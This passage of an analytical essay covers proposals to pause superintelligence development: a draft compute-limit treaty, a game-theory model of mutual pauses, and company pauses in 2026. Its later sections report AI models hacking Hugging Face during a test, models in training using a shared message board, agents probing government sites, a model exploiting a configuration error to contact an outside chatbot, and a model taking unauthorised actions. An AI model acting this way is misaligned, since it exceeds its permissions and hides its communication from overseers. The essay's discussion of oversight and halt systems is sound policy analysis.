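Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it was safe, which might take decades. The treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than several leading models had already used. Runs that used between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Anyone whose chips had more computing power than 16 H100s, AI chips that would together have cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored building. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, since these could make small training runs dangerous.

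Scher and colleagues argue that a country can't achieve much by pausing alone. If only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and if both countries paused without stopping anyone else, another might catch up within a couple of years. Counting chips is a much narrower form of control than Bostrom's worldwide surveillance, because AI training requires thousands of specialised chips that few factories can make. Policing research is harder, because people can develop ideas without a factory. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI, hurt industry and create some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think this risk is smaller than on the present course. They also admit that the political will for it does not yet exist.

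Many critics think countries will never pause together, because each would gain by racing while the others paused. Roussel and colleagues challenge this with game theory. In their model, two states each choose to pause or to race, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe that ruins both. The outcome depends mainly on *C*, the harm from that catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely, and on how far ahead one state is.

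| Situation | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Safe harmony | Both pause, because the danger outweighs any gain from racing |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to, and otherwise races |
| Subversion | The leader pauses, but the state behind races to overtake it |
| Preemption | Both race, because each fears defeat more than catastrophe |

Suppose, for simplicity, that the states are evenly matched, only the winner gains anything, and a state racing alone is sure to win. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later, which is worth 0.5. Racing alone is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, so cheating is the better choice only if *C* is below about 2.3. A government that thought extinction was at least three times as bad as victory was good would keep to a mutual pause. But if its rival were already racing, pausing would give up its chance of winning without removing the danger,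 so it would race too. A high *C* therefore makes agreement possible, but inspections would still be needed.

The paper, which has not been peer reviewed, supports its optimism with open letters and opinion polls showing that people worry more about AI than they used to. These are weak evidence of how the American and Chinese governments value the risks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) offers a different reason for hope, that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. That could change if the United States races. The United States could also lose the race, the race could start a war between nuclear powers whose leaders fear being overtaken, or both sides could lose control of AI.

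### What developers had done by December 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI company, dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic thus came close to admitting that competition could keep it from pausing even when its safeguards were inadequate.

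Events then made the danger less theoretical. In July, AI models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hacked the software platform Hugging Face during a test of their cybersecurity skills. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI discovered only afterwards that models in training had for months been able to use what amounted to a shared message board. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety. Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

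OpenAI paused training in September after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes this as the second pause in three months. A model in training had also exploited a configuration error to contact an outside chatbot. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. OpenAI has since introduced a system that can halt any model in its research programme within 35 seconds. These incidents killed nobody and are weak evidence about extinction, but they are good evidence that companies can lose track of what their systems are doing and can stop training when they choose to.

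Anthropic's chief executive changed his position in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that refusing to build AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, but that companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly. Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other American companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it.

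On 30 November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so it is wrong to treat the decision as a roll of the dice. He also announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January, to strengthen its safeguards. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller experiments continue and that Amodei wants laws requiring risk assessments, independent testing and external assessors within each company. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones, and it wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

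Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* criticises these measures because nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay, which the company had already mentioned to investors in October, before its shares went on sale. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) welcomes the essay but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is much shorter, he wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Amodei calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

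Gan's figures suggest that later danger would fall by a little over a quarter if Anthropic used every chip for safety research during a six-week delay and the research were as productive as he assumes. The company is doing much less than that, so the benefit is probably smaller. A few such delays would not produce the six halvings in his scenario, but they might still be worthwhile for the lives they protect.

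OpenAI has continued to release models while discussing limits. It postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety criteria but released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Employees of both companies said that some unreleased models were harder to control in internal tests. Five days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until people can reliably control them.

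Any limit on advanced AI needs a measure, and Pachocki has proposed perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that this score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the newer model was far more capable. A cap on perplexity alone would therefore have missed most of the progress of those years, which came from later stages of training.

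The companies have responded to the problem by pausing, moving staff to safety work and publishing information that helps their rivals. But each can stop only its own training, and Amodei himself says voluntary measures are not enough. The American and Chinese governments are best placed to apply the wider remedy, and both have acknowledged the danger in writing since 2023. If a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose is feasible and would not create a comparable danger, these two governments are responsible for the most serious omission at the end of 2026.
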